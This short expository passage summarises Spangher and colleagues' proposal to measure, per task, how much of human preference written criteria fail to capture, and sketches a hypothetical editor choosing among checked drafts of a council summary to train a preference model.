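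Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring, for each task, the part of people's preferences that written criteria miss. Where this gap is small, instructions and rubrics are probably enough. Where it is large and training can't close it, they suggest leaving more of the judgement to people, and say models may never do well at some of these tasks. They did not train a writing model to test these recommendations.

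If people were to judge the council summary, an editor could receive three drafts that had passed the checks, along with the complaints that no check could settle. She could then choose between the drafts without having to look for a reversed vote. Her choices could train a preference model on examples with fewer errors, although the complaints might have influenced those choices.
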